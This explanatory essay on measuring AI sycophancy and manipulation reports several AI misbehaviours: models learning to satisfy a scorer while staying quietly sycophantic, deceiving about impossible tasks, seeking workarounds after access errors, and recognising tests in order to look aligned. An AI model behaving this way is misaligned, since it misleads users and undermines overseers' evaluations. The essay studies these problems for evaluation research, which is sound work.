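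Training against a scorer can teach a model to satisfy the scorer without giving up the behaviour. Suppose 10 replies in 100 are sycophantic, and the scorer catches the 7 that gush but misses the 3 that quietly agree. After training, the model might produce 1 reply that gushes and 6 that quietly agree. The measured rate would have fallen by 86%, but the true rate by only 30%. The score would also be much less useful as a warning sign, because a sycophantic model and an honest one would both do well on it.

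GPT-5's results with real users are somewhat reassuring, because they improved about as much as the score on prepared conversations. But OpenAI does not say in the system card who or what judged the live replies. If the same kind of automated scorer judged both sets of replies, it could have missed the same subtle sycophancy in each.

OpenAI's work on deception in GPT-5 shows the problem more clearly. OpenAI gave the model impossible coding tasks, broken tools, and requests with essential material missing, then rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The first three tests in the next table closely resemble that training. The fourth, AbstentionBench, is a public test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions.

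| Test | Failures by the previous model, o3 | Failures by GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, the test that least resembled the training. AbstentionBench may be harder than the other tests, so the gap does not prove that the model had learned to pass particular tests. But it does show that the first three results would be a misleading forecast of general honesty.

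The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after it finished training the model. One test placed the model in a workplace task just after it had hit a barrier, such as an access error, and measured how often it looked for a workaround. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Astra's training could not have targeted that test, so the improvement is better evidence of a real change than a lower score on a test used as a reward.

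Even a new test can fail to detect manipulation if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, spent three days looking for strategic deception in Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A good result should lower the estimated probability of manipulation only if a manipulative model would have been less likely to produce it than a non-manipulative one.

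A developer that trains against one sycophancy score needs a second score that it never trains against, preferably based on people's judgements of answers known to be right or wrong. It should also stop treating the first score as a warning sign.

### Which stage of training to change

Before changing the rewards, a developer should check that they caused the problem. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of several training stages added to a model's persuasiveness. They began with a small Llama model that someone had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they trained it on text from conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, teaching it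 to prefer the one that had changed people's minds more.

The researchers divided 835 Americans into five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after each one. Four groups read arguments tailored to them, written by GPT-4 or by the small model at one of its three stages. The fifth read neutral texts.

| Text | Average change in opinion |
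|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Small model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After persuasive examples were added | 0.178 |
| After training on preferences was added | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive examples increased the effect by 73%, a modest but statistically significant gain (0.30 standard deviations). Training on preferences added almost nothing. If a developer had blamed the final model's score on the preference stage and removed that stage, nearly all of the problem would have remained.

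The study does not show that preference training is harmless in general. Its results are consistent with a further increase of up to about 0.06 points, more than three quarters of what the examples added. The preference pairs also came from the same collection as the examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and they trained directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Most importantly for evaluators, the pairs recorded which argument changed opinions rather than which answer won approval.

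A developer can borrow the method of saving the model after each training stage and testing every saved version. This costs far less than retraining and shows at which stage an indicator jumped. If the false approval rate was already high after the first stage, changing the weight on user feedback will probably not fix it.

### Weak evidence and costly reactions

Companies already act on weak evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to the reasoning version of GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to Astra a year later because, it told Axios, it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI added protections in both cases and released both models.

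People disagree about whether manipulation deserves the same treatment. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the decision looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to assess before a model is in use.

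A test that cannot tell manipulative models from harmless ones should not change a developer's estimate of how likely a model is to be manipulative, so its result is no reason to cancel a release or to feel reassured. Failing to catch a manipulative model would still do as much harm as before the test.

The same reasoning applies to flawed studies. If the critics of Wen and colleagues are right about the shortened texts, the reading experiment would probably have given similar results whether or not ordinary training teaches models to mislead, so those results should barely change a developer's estimate of whether it does. A sceptic can therefore accept the decision rule and still refuse to act on a dramatic result from a study they think is flawed.

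Sceptics also have good reason to worry that a low bar will often lead to unnecessary action. When the probability is exactly 10%, nine out of ten models that the developer acts on will be harmless. That is tolerable if acting means another round of tests. If it means cancelling a launch, the developer will cancel nine harmless launches for every harmful one it prevents, and staff will soon start looking for reasons to ignore the alarm.

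The case for acting early is stronger when the company does not bear all the harm from being wrong. A false alarm loses the company sales and time, but much of the harm from a missed one falls on users. Suppose a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, but the company bears only a fifth of that harm. For the company, a missed alarm is then only 1.8 times as bad as a false one, so the probability at which acting is worthwhile rises from 10% to 36%. The sign that raised the estimate to 14% would justify action if everyone's losses were counted, but not if only the company's were. This is a reason for outsiders to have some say in the threshold, even if the company's estimates are all honest.

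Evaluator manipulation is unusual in that it also harms the company training the model. If the company's ratings no longer track good work, it will spend money training models on them and may not know which of its products have improved. Even a company that considered only its own interests should want to check its evaluators.

### A delay that no incident prompted

The rule can justify precautions even without a warning sign. If missing real manipulation is at least 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for taking precautions is a 5% probability of manipulation or lower. A developer whose initial estimate is 5% already has enough reason to take them.

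Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precaution of this kind on 30 November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

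The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Almost all of the benefit would therefore have to come from the security and alignment work.

Amodei's reasons were much broader than evaluator manipulation. Pausing before pretraining doesn't correct ratings the company will collect later, but it gives staff time to check the people and reward models that will evaluate the next system, before there is a finished model that anyone wants to release.
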